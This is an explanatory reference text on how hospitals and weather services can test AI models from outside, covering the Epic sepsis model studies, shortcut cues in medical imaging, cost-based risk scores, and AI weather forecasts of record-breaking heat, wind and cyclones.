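A hospital can test a model before anyone relies on it. Technical staff connect the model to live patient records and store every score with the time it appeared, without showing them to anyone. Some months later, they compare the scores with what happened to the patients.

The scores have to stay hidden from doctors because an alarm can change the outcome it predicts. A doctor who sees one may give antibiotics early and prevent the illness, which makes a correct alarm look false. The doctor may also order tests, find a borderline case and record a diagnosis that nobody would otherwise have made, which makes a doubtful alarm look right. Live records are also a harder test than old ones, because an archive can give the model information it could not have had on the day. For example, if a blood result reached the ward two hours late, the archive may still list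 it under the time when the nurse drew the sample.

Before looking at any results, the hospital has to decide what counts as the illness and when it began. It also has to set the latest time at which a score still counts, because even an accurate alarm is no use after the doctor has made the diagnosis.

The staff then work out sensitivity and positive predictive value at several thresholds, counting only the alarms that came in time, to see how much work each threshold would create. They also check calibration. Some vendors don't intend the score as a probability, so a hospital using one of these scores needs its own table showing what happened to past patients who scored, for example, 20 or 60.

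Finally, the staff repeat the calculation by age, sex, race and ward, because a model can work well on average but badly for one group. Small numbers usually make this difficult. To estimate a sensitivity of about 60% to within ten percentage points, a hospital needs about 92 patients with sepsis. If it sees 30 cases a month, that takes about three months. For a group that makes up a tenth of those cases, it takes about two and a half years, by which time the patients or the model may well have changed.

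### The Epic Sepsis Model at Michigan

Hundreds of hospitals were using the first version of the model when Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. They used 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019, with a score every 15 minutes, and left out stays in which the model could have alerted the staff. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of the stays, or about 7%. At a threshold of 6, which is within the range Epic recommends, the model flagged 6,971 stays and missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases. The rest follows from these counts:

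sepsis cases flagged: 2,552 − 1,709 = 843

sensitivity: 843 / 2,552 = 33%

positive predictive value: 843 / 6,971 = 12%

flagged stays per true case: 6,971 / 843 = 8.3

Staff would have had to check about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis, and the model would still have raised no alarm for two out of three cases. Flagging the same 18% of stays at random would have caught 18% of the cases, and about 7% of the flagged patients would have had sepsis. The model beat random flagging on both measures by less than a factor of two.

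Even the figure of eight patients per case is too favourable, because doctors were already treating most of the 843 patients the model caught. Only 183 had not received antibiotics in time. If the alarm is meant to find patients who would otherwise be treated late, it found one for every 38 stays it flagged. *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* (Jercich) reports that Epic cited the same 183 patients as evidence that the model was useful. Both readings are fair, because whether 38 checks are worth one earlier treatment depends on how long a check takes and what the nurses would otherwise have done with the time.

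The AUC was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 on Epic's own fact sheet (Becker's Hospital Review, *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*). Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to flag more patients, and had skipped the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. The choice of threshold can't explain the low AUC, because AUC doesn't depend on it. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms but missed even more than 67% of the cases. Epic's point about tuning is stronger, and results from the second version give it some support.

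Much of the gap probably came from different definitions of sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that one of the Michigan researchers said Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes. A billing code records that a patient had sepsis at some point during the stay but is a poor guide to the hour when it began, which is needed to judge whether a warning came early.

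The researchers also objected that the model was proprietary. Epic answered that administrators at customer hospitals could see the full formula and its inputs, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. The first version is a logistic regression, a weighted sum of inputs that the software converts into a score, so an administrator could read it. But the Michigan test required only stored scores, their times and the patients' records, which any customer has, so it could be done without the formula.

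Other hospitals got poor results too. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues tested the Epic sepsis model in two county emergency departments (*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, 2024). They found a sensitivity of 14.7%, a positive predictive value of 7.6% and a median warning time of zero minutes.

### An alarm that followed the doctors

The Michigan researchers had counted only scores from before a patient met the definition of sepsis, but doctors often suspect sepsis and start treating it before then. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, therefore moved the cut-off earlier. They took 77,582 stays at the same hospital, 3,766 of them with sepsis, and found the first order that suggested a doctor suspected sepsis: antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a lactate test or a blood culture (a test for bacteria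 in the blood). In 85% of the sepsis cases, such an order came before the patient met the definition. They then scored the model three times.

| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the definition | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first suggestive order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row the model does no better than chance. Its positive predictive value is 5%, and 4.9% of all stays involved sepsis, so a flagged patient was no more likely to have sepsis than any other patient.

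The likely reason is that the model relied partly on the doctors' own suspicions. Its inputs included antibiotic orders, and patients on antibiotics are much more likely to have sepsis. An order therefore predicts sepsis very well in old records, but it is useless on the ward because the doctor who placed it already suspects an infection. The order is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the answer in the training data but isn't a sound basis for it. Treatment can also mislead a model in the opposite direction. A pneumonia model learned that asthma lowered the risk of death because hospitals had treated asthma patients so intensively.

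A more innocent explanation is that early predictions are harder because less is known about the patient. The median number of laboratory and medication orders was 22 at the first suggestive order and 79 when the patient met the definition. To separate the two explanations, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no doctors' orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, while that of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47. If the simple model is a fair guide, more than half of the fall in Epic's AUC came from predicting earlier and the rest from losing the information in doctors' orders. The simple model also nearly matched Epic's in one comparison and beat it in the other, which reflects somewhat poorly on the commercial product.

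Epic replied, in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, that other organisations had published evidence of the model helping patients. One study found 44% lower odds of dying from sepsis in hospital after staff began receiving the alarm, but it compared patients before and after the change and identified them by billing codes. Staff who are watching for sepsis record more mild cases, which lowers the death rate even if treatment does not improve. An alarm that repeats what a doctor already suspects might still help by prompting action on a half-formed suspicion, but it would not be the early warning that hospitals thought they had.

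Any hospital that stores the scores and the times of its doctors' orders can repeat this test without access to the model.

### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It adds up the outputs of many small decision trees instead of weighting each input once, so it is harder to read than the old formula. A hospital can also retrain it on its own patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems, each of which had adjusted the model to local data. They set a separate threshold for each system so that sensitivity was always 60%.

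| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC before sepsis | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUC before the first suggestive order | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Threshold | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new version beat the old one at every site. It also passed the test that the first version failed, since cutting off the scores at the first suggestive order lowered its AUC by no more than 0.03.

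One hospital can't just use another's threshold. Michigan reached 60% sensitivity at a score of 14, while Emory reached it at 37. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more of its cases.

The 60% covers only some of the sepsis cases, as the bottom row of the table shows. The model's scores are unreliable in the first hour unless the patient has had a blood count. On Epic's advice, the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis before the scores became reliable, which removed 30% of the cases at Michigan. The model caught 60% of the remaining 70%, or about 42% of all sepsis cases.

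These four systems were already showing the alarms to staff. Under the Sepsis-3 definition they used, a patient counts as having sepsis only if a doctor has ordered cultures and antibiotics, so an alarm that prompts a doctor to order both can help create the case it predicted. Sepsis rates did not change after the switch, so this effect was probably small.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided the problem by running the model silently at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, in New England. They trained it on about 250,000 local visits from early 2023 and tested it on 198,494 visits from 2024. At a threshold of 9, it flagged 21% of visits and caught 82% of the sepsis cases, and staff would have had to check 8.7 patients for each true case. The old version needed about as many checks per case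 at Michigan in 2018 and 2019 but caught 33% of cases. The median warning time was 3.4 hours.

The same scores looked better or worse depending on the definition of sepsis. Sepsis-3 gave 5,832 cases and an AUC of 0.89. The definition used in American hospital quality reports gave 2,366 cases and an AUC of 0.94, and one designed for public health surveillance gave 3,881 cases and an AUC of 0.85. A vendor allowed to choose the definition after seeing the results could report only the highest AUC.

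The model also worked best where patients differed most from one another. Its AUC for predicting sepsis within the next eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department and 0.76 in intensive care, where nearly everyone is very ill. Calibration was relatively poor. No threshold gave a positive predictive value above 50%, which means at least half of the alerts were false at any threshold.

Dutta and colleagues address the question Kamran and colleagues had raised, and conclude that the new version lost no significant accuracy when they counted only scores from before treatment. This is hard to reconcile with their own finding that the AUC for Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they cut off the scores at the first lactate test. Their measure of precision rose at the same time, so the cut-off may have changed which patients they were comparing, and the fall may be weak evidence about the model.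 A hospital would want to check this on its own data.

Researchers at Tufts, a group of three hospitals around Boston, found that whether they counted patients or predictions affected the results even more than the definition did. In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) ran the new version silently over 31,951 stays, without adjusting it to local patients. The model had an AUC of 0.86 and six false alarms for every true one when they used each patient's highest score, but an AUC of 0.62 and 24 false alarms for every true one when they evaluated every prediction separately. They argue that the first method overstates the model's performance. It ignores false alarms from more than eight hours before sepsis began, and patients without sepsis typically went home within five hours, which left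 little time for a false alarm.

The second method doesn't always give such a bad result. Wong, Currey and colleagues got 0.75 to 0.86 when they scored each prediction over the next four hours, and Dutta and colleagues got 0.84 over eight hours. Both groups had adjusted the model to local patients. Tufts also started counting two hours after admission, which may have removed some of the easiest cases.

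Hospitals often mute an alarm for some hours after it goes off, which Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend to protect staff from constant interruptions. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUC dropped to 0.53, perhaps because early false alarms silenced later correct ones. A hospital that plans to mute alarms should therefore test the model with muting switched on.

The Tufts results also show that a subgroup audit can reveal large differences but may miss smaller ones when a group has few cases. At the same threshold, the model caught 67% of sepsis cases in patients over 69 but only 35% in those under 34. It wrongly flagged 32% of the older patients without sepsis and fewer than 1% of the younger ones. That difference is too large to be chance, and a hospital could respond by setting separate thresholds by age. Sensitivity was 63% for white patients and 60% for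 Black patients, but this comparison is less informative because the second figure comes from only 77 cases. The true value could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 71%. Tufts found no sign of a racial gap, but it could easily have missed one of ten percentage points.

### Hospital markings in chest X-rays

The sepsis model's shortcut was visible in its list of inputs, but nobody can find a shortcut this way in a network that reads images, because its only inputs are pixels.

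In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained networks on X-rays from two American hospital systems and tested them on a third. The collection held 158,323 images. Pneumonia was present in 34% of the images from Mount Sinai, in New York, but in about 1% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and from Indiana University's network. A model trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two systems and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

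The researchers then trained a network to tell which hospital system an image came from, and it was right more than 99.9% of the time. Hospitals use different scanners, and their technicians place different left and right markers in the corner of the image. A network that can recognise Mount Sinai images can do well without using any information from the lungs. A rule that rated every Mount Sinai image as riskier than every NIH image would have had an AUC of 0.861. The rule is useless in Indiana, where all the images come from one place.

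To confirm this, the researchers selected training images so that pneumonia was ten times as common at one hospital as at the other. Accuracy improved on new images from those two hospitals but not on images from Indiana.

The test on outside images exposed the problem. A hospital that could not see inside the model could have run the same test by submitting its own X-rays and comparing the results with its diagnoses. It would have learned that the model did worse than promised, but not why. Building the network that recognised hospitals also required no access to the pneumonia model, only images from several places and someone able to train it. The last experiment required retraining the pneumonia model, and if the model were a commercial product, only its developer could do that.

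### COVID-19 detectors

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, developers had few X-rays from patients with the disease. They often took these from one public collection and X-rays of comparison patients, who were healthy or had other illnesses, from another. Every difference between the two collections then became a clue to the diagnosis. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such detectors. The networks classified new images from their training collections nearly perfectly but did much worse on images from elsewhere.

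To find out why, the researchers used explanation methods that highlight the pixels that most influence the output. These pixels were often in text markers and at the edges of the image instead of in the lungs. A second technique altered an X-ray until the network classified it as the other class, and the alterations included changes to the markers.

The paper also warns that external validation can miss a shortcut, because the shortcut may work just as well in the new hospital. Suppose staff everywhere use a portable scanner for patients too ill to stand. A network that recognises portable scanners would then seem to detect severe illness in every hospital that tested it, but it would fail on severely ill patients who could stand and so were scanned on a fixed machine.

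A user could have run the outside test here too. The highlighting methods require the network's parameters, which a vendor may not share, but a user who can submit images can run a cruder test by editing them. If blacking out the lungs barely changes the score, or covering the corner marker changes it a lot, the model is relying on something other than disease.

### Cost as a stand-in for illness

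A model can also mislead by accurately predicting the wrong thing. Many American health systems use a risk score to choose patients for extra care, such as more nursing support and easier appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, examined one such score at a large academic hospital, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The model did not use race as an input. Its developers had trained it to predict each patient's medical costs over the next year, assuming that sicker patients cost more.

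Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same illnesses, partly because they had less access to care. At the score threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. If the programme had selected patients equally by illness, Black patients would have made up 46.5% of those selected instead of 17.7%.

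This model would have passed an ordinary silent test. It predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so an audit by race that used cost as the outcome would have shown little wrong. The researchers exposed the problem by comparing the scores with the number of chronic conditions instead. Any hospital that had the scores and its patients' diagnoses and race could have done this without seeing inside the model, but someone would have had to ask what the model had learned to predict and whether that was what the hospital wanted to know. Correcting the model required the developer, which worked with the researchers to retrain it to predict a mixture of cost and health. This reduced the measured bias by 84%.

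*Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) examines this case and the Epic Sepsis Model in discussing how hospitals and vendors can leave it unclear who should validate and correct a model.

Sepsis models have a milder version of the same problem. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* surveyed 153 clinicians, using descriptions of eight real sepsis cases, about when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition, which developers use to train many of these models. A model that gives 3.4 hours' warning of that moment, as Epic's new version did at Mass General Brigham, could therefore still alert a doctor more than three hours after the doctor would want to act. Eight written cases are a small sample, and sepsis is easier to spot in a description chosen for a sepsis survey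 than on a busy ward. But the comparison suggests that hospitals should measure warning time from the decision to treat rather than from the formal definition.

### Race in images

Experts can't see the last kind of cue even when they know it is there. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from their scans alone, which radiologists can't do. The AUC was 0.91 to 0.99 for chest X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms, and it stayed high on images from other hospitals.

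The researchers looked for an ordinary explanation of how the networks predicted race and didn't find one. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and breast density with an AUC of 0.61. The networks could still predict race after the researchers filtered the images so heavily that a person could no longer recognise them as X-rays.

Two common safeguards are weak. Leaving race out of the data doesn't stop an image model from detecting it, and a radiologist who inspects the images for racial cues won't find them. This doesn't show that a network trained to find disease uses race to do so. But if doctors missed a disease more often in Black patients in the past, a network trained on their diagnoses could learn to repeat the pattern without anyone noticing the cue behind it.

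A large hospital could repeat the experiment, because training a network to predict race requires scans and patients' reported race but no access to the diagnostic model. It would learn only that the cue is present in its scans. To find out whether patients are worse off, it would have to compare the diagnostic model's errors by race, which it can also do without inspecting the model. But if it found a gap, it would need to inspect the model to tell whether the cause was race or something correlated with race, such as older scanners at clinics that see more Black patients.

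Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) later had that access and found, in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, that disease classifiers do use demographic shortcuts. They could correct the models to make error rates similar across groups at the original hospital, but the correction often failed at a new one. A vendor's assurance that it has removed racial bias therefore doesn't replace the hospital's own comparison of errors by race.

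## Testing a weather predictor on record-breaking and rare events

Record-breaking weather has no equal in a place's past, so a weather service can't wait for more examples to judge a model, as a hospital can when it has too few patients from one group. AI weather models learn from about forty years of data, so their training covers record-breaking events worst. People also need warnings most for these events, because they prepare for the weather they remember.

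A good average score is almost no evidence that a model predicts record-breaking and rare events well. In 2020, temperatures over land broke local heat records in 162,751 of about 179 million combinations of place and time, or one in 1,100. If a model's squared error were ten times as large in those cases as in all others, its average squared error would rise by less than 1%. For the same reason, predicting records correctly does very little to reduce the average error that a network is trained to minimize.

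### Local records in 2018 and 2020

The count of records comes from Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. They used ERA5, the reconstruction of past weather on which most AI weather models train. For each calendar month at each of 244,450 land points, they found the highest temperature, the lowest temperature and the highest wind speed between 1979 and 2017, and counted any more extreme value in a test year as a record. There were also 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in 2020. One heatwave can break the record at thousands of neighbouring points, so there were far fewer separate events than records.

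The researchers compared three AI models, GraphCast from Google DeepMind, Pangu-Weather from Huawei, and Fuxi from Fudan University, with HRES, ECMWF's highest-resolution physics-based forecast. They used 2018 and 2020 because a public archive had GraphCast's forecasts for those years. The archive had Fuxi's forecasts only for 2020.

Across all weather in 2020, GraphCast and Fuxi predicted temperature better than HRES at most lead times, and all three AI models predicted wind better. But HRES had smaller errors than the AI models for record-breaking heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time. Its advantage was largest in the first few days and shrank beyond five days. The same pattern appeared in 2018, in every season and in most climate zones.

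The AI models mostly forecast heat records too cool, cold records too mild and wind records too weak, and their error grew almost in a straight line with the margin by which the weather beat the old record. HRES underestimated heat and wind records only slightly, and its error on cold records stayed nearly constant however extreme the cold. The AI models also forecast too few records and tended to miss the same ones, so averaging their three forecasts would not have cancelled these errors.

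Zhang and colleagues attribute this to how the models learn. A network trained on data from 1979 to 2017 in effect interpolates between weather patterns from those years, and its forecasts behave as if they had a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data. The equations in HRES have no such cap, because the same physical laws apply above the old record as below it.

### Why a perfect average misses records

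Another possible explanation for the cap doesn't depend on the weather being unfamiliar. GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi each give a single forecast, and developers train such models to keep their typical error small. The safest forecast is therefore the average of the possible outcomes.

Suppose that, given what anyone can know today, Thursday's temperature is equally likely to be 36, 38, 40 or 42 °C, and that the local record is 39.5 °C. The best possible average forecast is 39 °C. On the Thursdays that break the record, the temperature is 40 or 42 °C, so the forecast is 2 degrees too low on average. On those above 41 °C, it is 3 degrees too low. The error grows with the margin by which the record is broken, as it did in the test, even though the forecaster made no mistake.

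HRES computes one possible course of the weather rather than an average, and it sometimes overshoots a record and sometimes misses it. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) shows that this matters for heat records, on which HRES had much smaller errors in 2022 than the mean of ECMWF's own physics-based ensemble. Both use the same kind of physics, so missing physics can't explain the ensemble mean's larger errors.

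Zhang and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They also compared HRES with GraphCast in cases where both had forecast a record, whether or not one occurred, and HRES still did better. HRES also did better when they scaled the forecasts up and down to test whether making GraphCast's forecasts more extreme would catch more records without adding false alarms.

The choice of which data to treat as the truth is a harder problem for their result. Following common practice, they scored the main AI models against ERA5 but HRES against ECMWF's operational analysis, the estimate of the atmosphere from which HRES starts. When ERA5 showed a temperature record, this analysis tended to be slightly less extreme, which probably gave HRES an easier target. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) repeated the 2020 comparison on a coarser grid and scored all four models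 against the same data. On ERA5's temperature records, the three AI models beat HRES two days ahead when all were scored against ERA5, but HRES beat them when all were scored against the analysis. For observed wind records, HRES had smaller errors whichever dataset was used.

One result from the original test addresses this well. Zhang and colleagues also tried a version of GraphCast that DeepMind had trained further on ECMWF's analyses from 2016 to 2021, a period that includes the test year. They scored it and HRES against the same analyses, and HRES still scored better. But this version of GraphCast also forecasts an average of the possible outcomes, so the result doesn't show whether an AI model that forecasts a range of outcomes would fail in the same way.

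### AI ensembles on the records of 2022

Zhang and colleagues did not include AI ensembles, but expected them to have similar trouble with record-breaking events because the ensembles train on the same data. In two preprints from October 2026, tests on the weather of 2022 mostly contradict this expectation for temperature.

Wessel and colleagues compared two DeepMind ensembles, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. WeatherGen is the operational form of GenCast, and WeatherNext 2 has the four-network design described at the start of this reference. They also included a version of ECMWF's ensemble statistically corrected for its past errors, which is closer to what weather services issue.

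The main measure was the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A 30% forecast scores 0.49 if a record is broken and 0.09 if it isn't. The test includes every place and time, so a model can't improve its score by predicting records everywhere.

| Heat records over land, 2022 | ECMWF ensemble | ECMWF, corrected | WeatherGen | WeatherNext 2 |
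|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement in Brier score over ECMWF, 3 days ahead | – | 14% | 21% | 24% |
| Records hotter than every member | 39–45% | 9–16% | 11–21% | 9–17% |
| Records observed for each one forecast, 3 days ahead | 1.48 | 0.72 | about 0.95 | 0.97 |

ECMWF's raw ensemble gave no warning of about two in five records, because none of its 50 members reached the temperature that occurred. On 19 July 2022, London was hotter than any member had predicted 36 hours or even 12 hours earlier. The AI ensembles, WeatherGen in particular, assigned substantial probability to temperatures near the right value. But the third column of the table shows that a statistical correction to ECMWF's ensemble, which takes little compute, eliminates most of these misses. A weather service that compares a new AI model with an uncorrected physics-based ensemble will therefore overestimate the gain from the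 AI model.

These results also depend on the reference dataset. ERA5 contained 622,799 record cases in 2022 and ECMWF's analysis contained 795,818, but only 317,268 appeared in both. When Wessel and colleagues scored the models against ERA5, the AI ensembles lost much of their advantage, and ECMWF's ensemble was better at predicting whether a record would fall at some lead times. To partly resolve this, they used thermometer readings from 5,778 weather stations. WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for station records by 10% at 72 hours and 19% at 84 hours. The AI ensembles still had no member hot enough for half of these records, while ECMWF's had none hot enough for 62 to 63%.

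Van Velthoven and colleagues tested cold and wind as well as heat, and measured how the models performed as the weather went further beyond the old record. They expressed this distance in standard deviations of the place's yearly extremes for that calendar month from 1979 to 2021. Their score accounts for both the chance of a record and its severity. In forecasts of heat two days ahead, four AI ensembles beat ECMWF's by 18 to 34% at the old record and by 55 to 62% at two standard deviations beyond it, whereas a soft cap should have made their lead shrink with distance.

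Most of that gain came from cases in which no record fell. For WeatherNext 2 at the old record, about 99% of it did, because ECMWF's ensemble had given more probability to records that never came. When a heat record did fall, WeatherNext 2's forecasts were 3% worse than ECMWF's. At two standard deviations they were 18% worse, although that figure comes from only 28 combinations of place and time. Fewer false alarms are a benefit, but an emergency planner who wants to know whether the model will warn of the next disaster needs the results for records that fell. For cold extremes that occurred, the AI models did forecast better than ECMWF's ensemble.

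Results were least consistent for wind. One of the four models beat ECMWF's ensemble throughout. Two others stopped beating it on the most extreme winds at longer lead times, and the smallest model, GenCast-mini, was worse from the start. A weather service could reasonably rely on the better AI ensembles for record heat after checking them against its own stations, but it has much less reason to rely on them for record wind.

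A local record is also a mild test of extrapolation. A network trained on global data has had many examples of temperatures that are unheard of in London but ordinary in Baghdad. Zhang and colleagues mention that GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented rain of 2024 well, perhaps because the rain resembled earlier storms in other regions. Researchers have to control what goes into the training data to test how a model handles weather that has no equal anywhere in it.

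### Training without the strongest cyclones

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested whether FourCastNet, an early AI weather model from Nvidia, could predict "gray swans", events that are physically possible but absent from the historical record. To imitate these, they removed strong storms from the training data and then tested the model on strong storms that had really happened.

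Stronger cyclones have lower air pressure at their centres. The researchers deleted every training sample in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hPa, which is roughly equivalent to removing all storms of Category 3 and above. This cut the data by a quarter. To rule out the smaller dataset as the cause of any failure, they trained a control version on data with a quarter of the samples removed at random, but no strong storms removed. They trained each version five times from different random starting points, and tested them all on the 20 strongest cyclones of 2018 to 2023, with pressures below 970 hPa.

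Hurricane Lee's winds, for example, rose by 85 mph in a day in 2023. Nearly all of the 255 forecasts from the full and control versions predicted that its pressure would fall below 970 hPa, though about a day late. Every forecast from the version trained without strong storms predicted that Lee would first weaken and then strengthen slowly, and none had its pressure falling below 980 hPa within five days. The forecasts for the other storms followed the same pattern. When the researchers started a forecast from a storm that was already stronger than any in the training data, this version predicted that it would weaken towards the strengths in that data. A forecaster would have seen a moderate hurricane and no sign of an error.

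The usual scores didn't reveal the failure. All three versions were about equally accurate for global weather, tropical weather, weak cyclones and the paths of the strongest storms. A weather service choosing between them on standard benchmarks could have picked the one that cannot produce a Category 5 storm.

Some knowledge did carry over from one ocean to another. The researchers trained two more versions, one without strong storms in the western Pacific and one without them in the North Atlantic. Each version forecast that every severe storm in the ocean with the missing examples would strengthen, and many of the forecasts went well below 970 hPa. For 3 of 13 Pacific storms, the version without Pacific examples matched the full one. Deep storms outside the tropics stayed in the training data throughout but didn't help the versions forecast hurricanes. These storms get their energy from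 contrasts between warm and cold air, while hurricanes get theirs from the heat released by condensing water, and the relationship between wind and pressure also differs.

So for this model it mattered whether the training data included a storm of the same kind and similar strength from anywhere in the world. By that standard, Hurricane Melissa was not a gray swan for today's models, because Category 5 storms happen several times a year.

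The experiment covers one kind of weather and one fairly old model, which gives single forecasts. The researchers expect other AI models to fail in the same way because they learn in the same way, but they say this needs testing. That would take a lot of computing, since each of the 25 training runs in this experiment took about a week on four powerful chips. A user who has only the finished model can't run the test, but its developer can, and a large customer could ask for it.

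### Good tracks and poor intensities in one model

FourCastNet stayed accurate on storm tracks but lost its accuracy on intensity. In real forecasts in 2025, ECMWF's AI model also predicted tracks well but had negative skill on intensity. Its accuracy on tracks therefore gave forecasters no grounds for trusting its intensity forecasts.

Broad winds around a cyclone carry it along, and such winds are common in any year, so Sun and colleagues consider a cyclone's track easier to learn than its intensity. Intensity depends on a small core that ERA5's grid blurs, which makes the storms in the training data weaker than real ones. Even a network that reproduced ERA5 perfectly would therefore underestimate a hurricane's intensity.

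In tests, ECMWF's correction of August 2026 removed about two-thirds of the intensity error. A correction added to the forecast can't supply information that the forecast lacks. If a model gives 80 knots for every storm between 80 and 160, no adjustment will tell them apart, but if it is always 40 knots too low, adding 40 fixes it. The size of the improvement therefore suggests that much of the error was consistent, and that the model's output already contained useful information about how strong a storm would become. It is unknown whether the correction also works for storms stronger than those used to tune it. Until ECMWF extends the correction to the ensemble, the ensemble and the single forecast will show different strengths for the same storm.

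Newer ensembles have narrowed the gap but not closed it. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and the model behind WeatherNext 2 on 178 tropical cyclones. The operational models improved on ECMWF's ensemble by a larger percentage near cyclones than globally. But their storms were still close in strength to those in ERA5, even though developers had trained the models further on ECMWF's sharper analyses.

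According to *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025), Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone tracks from 2020 to 2024 better than physics-based models overall but did worse on the few storms that turned abruptly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023. Those storms pose the most danger to coastal cities that lie off the expected path.

### Disturbing the atmosphere on purpose

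A weather service can learn how a model behaves outside its training data without waiting for rare weather. It can change the starting state and check whether the forecast responds as physics requires. The service needs a copy of the model that accepts any starting state, but it doesn't need to inspect the parameters.

Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, tried this on Pangu-Weather. They began with an average atmosphere, for example the mean of many winters, which is smoother than any real day. The model would normally turn this into ordinary weather, so they worked out how much it changed the average state in one step and subtracted that amount each time:

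next state = *N*(current state) − [*N*(average state) − average state] + added heating

Here *N* is one step of the model. Without an added disturbance or heating, the simulated atmosphere stays unchanged, so any change comes from what the researchers added. They expected the model to fail because nothing in its training prevents a disturbance over Japan from changing the weather in Brazil an hour later, whereas signals in the real atmosphere travel at limited speeds.

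It didn't fail in any of four experiments:

- Weak, steady heating of the tropics produced winds blowing in towards the heat, and waves that spread slowly into higher latitudes over 20 days.
- A trough of low pressure at the start of the North Pacific storm track grew into storms with realistic fronts, and small secondary storms appeared in the cold air behind them.
- The researchers lowered the pressure surface in one place and left the air at rest. Air first rushed towards the low and then turned as the Earth's rotation deflected it. After six hours it was blowing around the low, about as quickly as theory predicts.
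- Weak tropical lows died out, while those deeper than about 5 hPa grew into hurricanes. When the researchers removed all moisture from the air, the strongest of them decayed.

The last result is the most useful to a supervisor. A hurricane can't form without moisture, and the training data contains no completely dry atmosphere, so the model had no example to copy.

Medicine has few tests like this. Someone can black out part of an X-ray and see how a risk score changes, but no equation gives the score that should result. Meteorologists know from theory and observation how the atmosphere should respond to a disturbance, even when they can't explain how the network produces its answer.

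Hakim and Masanam judged the results mostly by whether the patterns looked right, and they didn't run the same experiments on a physics-based model. The disturbances were also modest, so a model could pass all four tests and still be unable to produce a Category 5 storm, as FourCastNet was when trained without the right examples. *Dynamical Tests For Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Models* (Hakim, 2025) proposes adding such tests to the routine evaluation of new models. This would be inexpensive because the code is public and the experiments run on ordinary processors.

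### Small errors that grow too slowly

Another physical test starts two forecasts from almost the same state and follows the difference between them. In a physics-based model, a tiny difference grows fastest at first, inside storm clouds, and then spreads to larger scales. According to the abstract of Selz and Craig's *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, it reaches even the largest weather patterns after about two weeks. This growth, the butterfly effect in its strict sense, limits how far ahead anyone can forecast, because each tenfold improvement in the accuracy of the starting state adds less warning than the one before.

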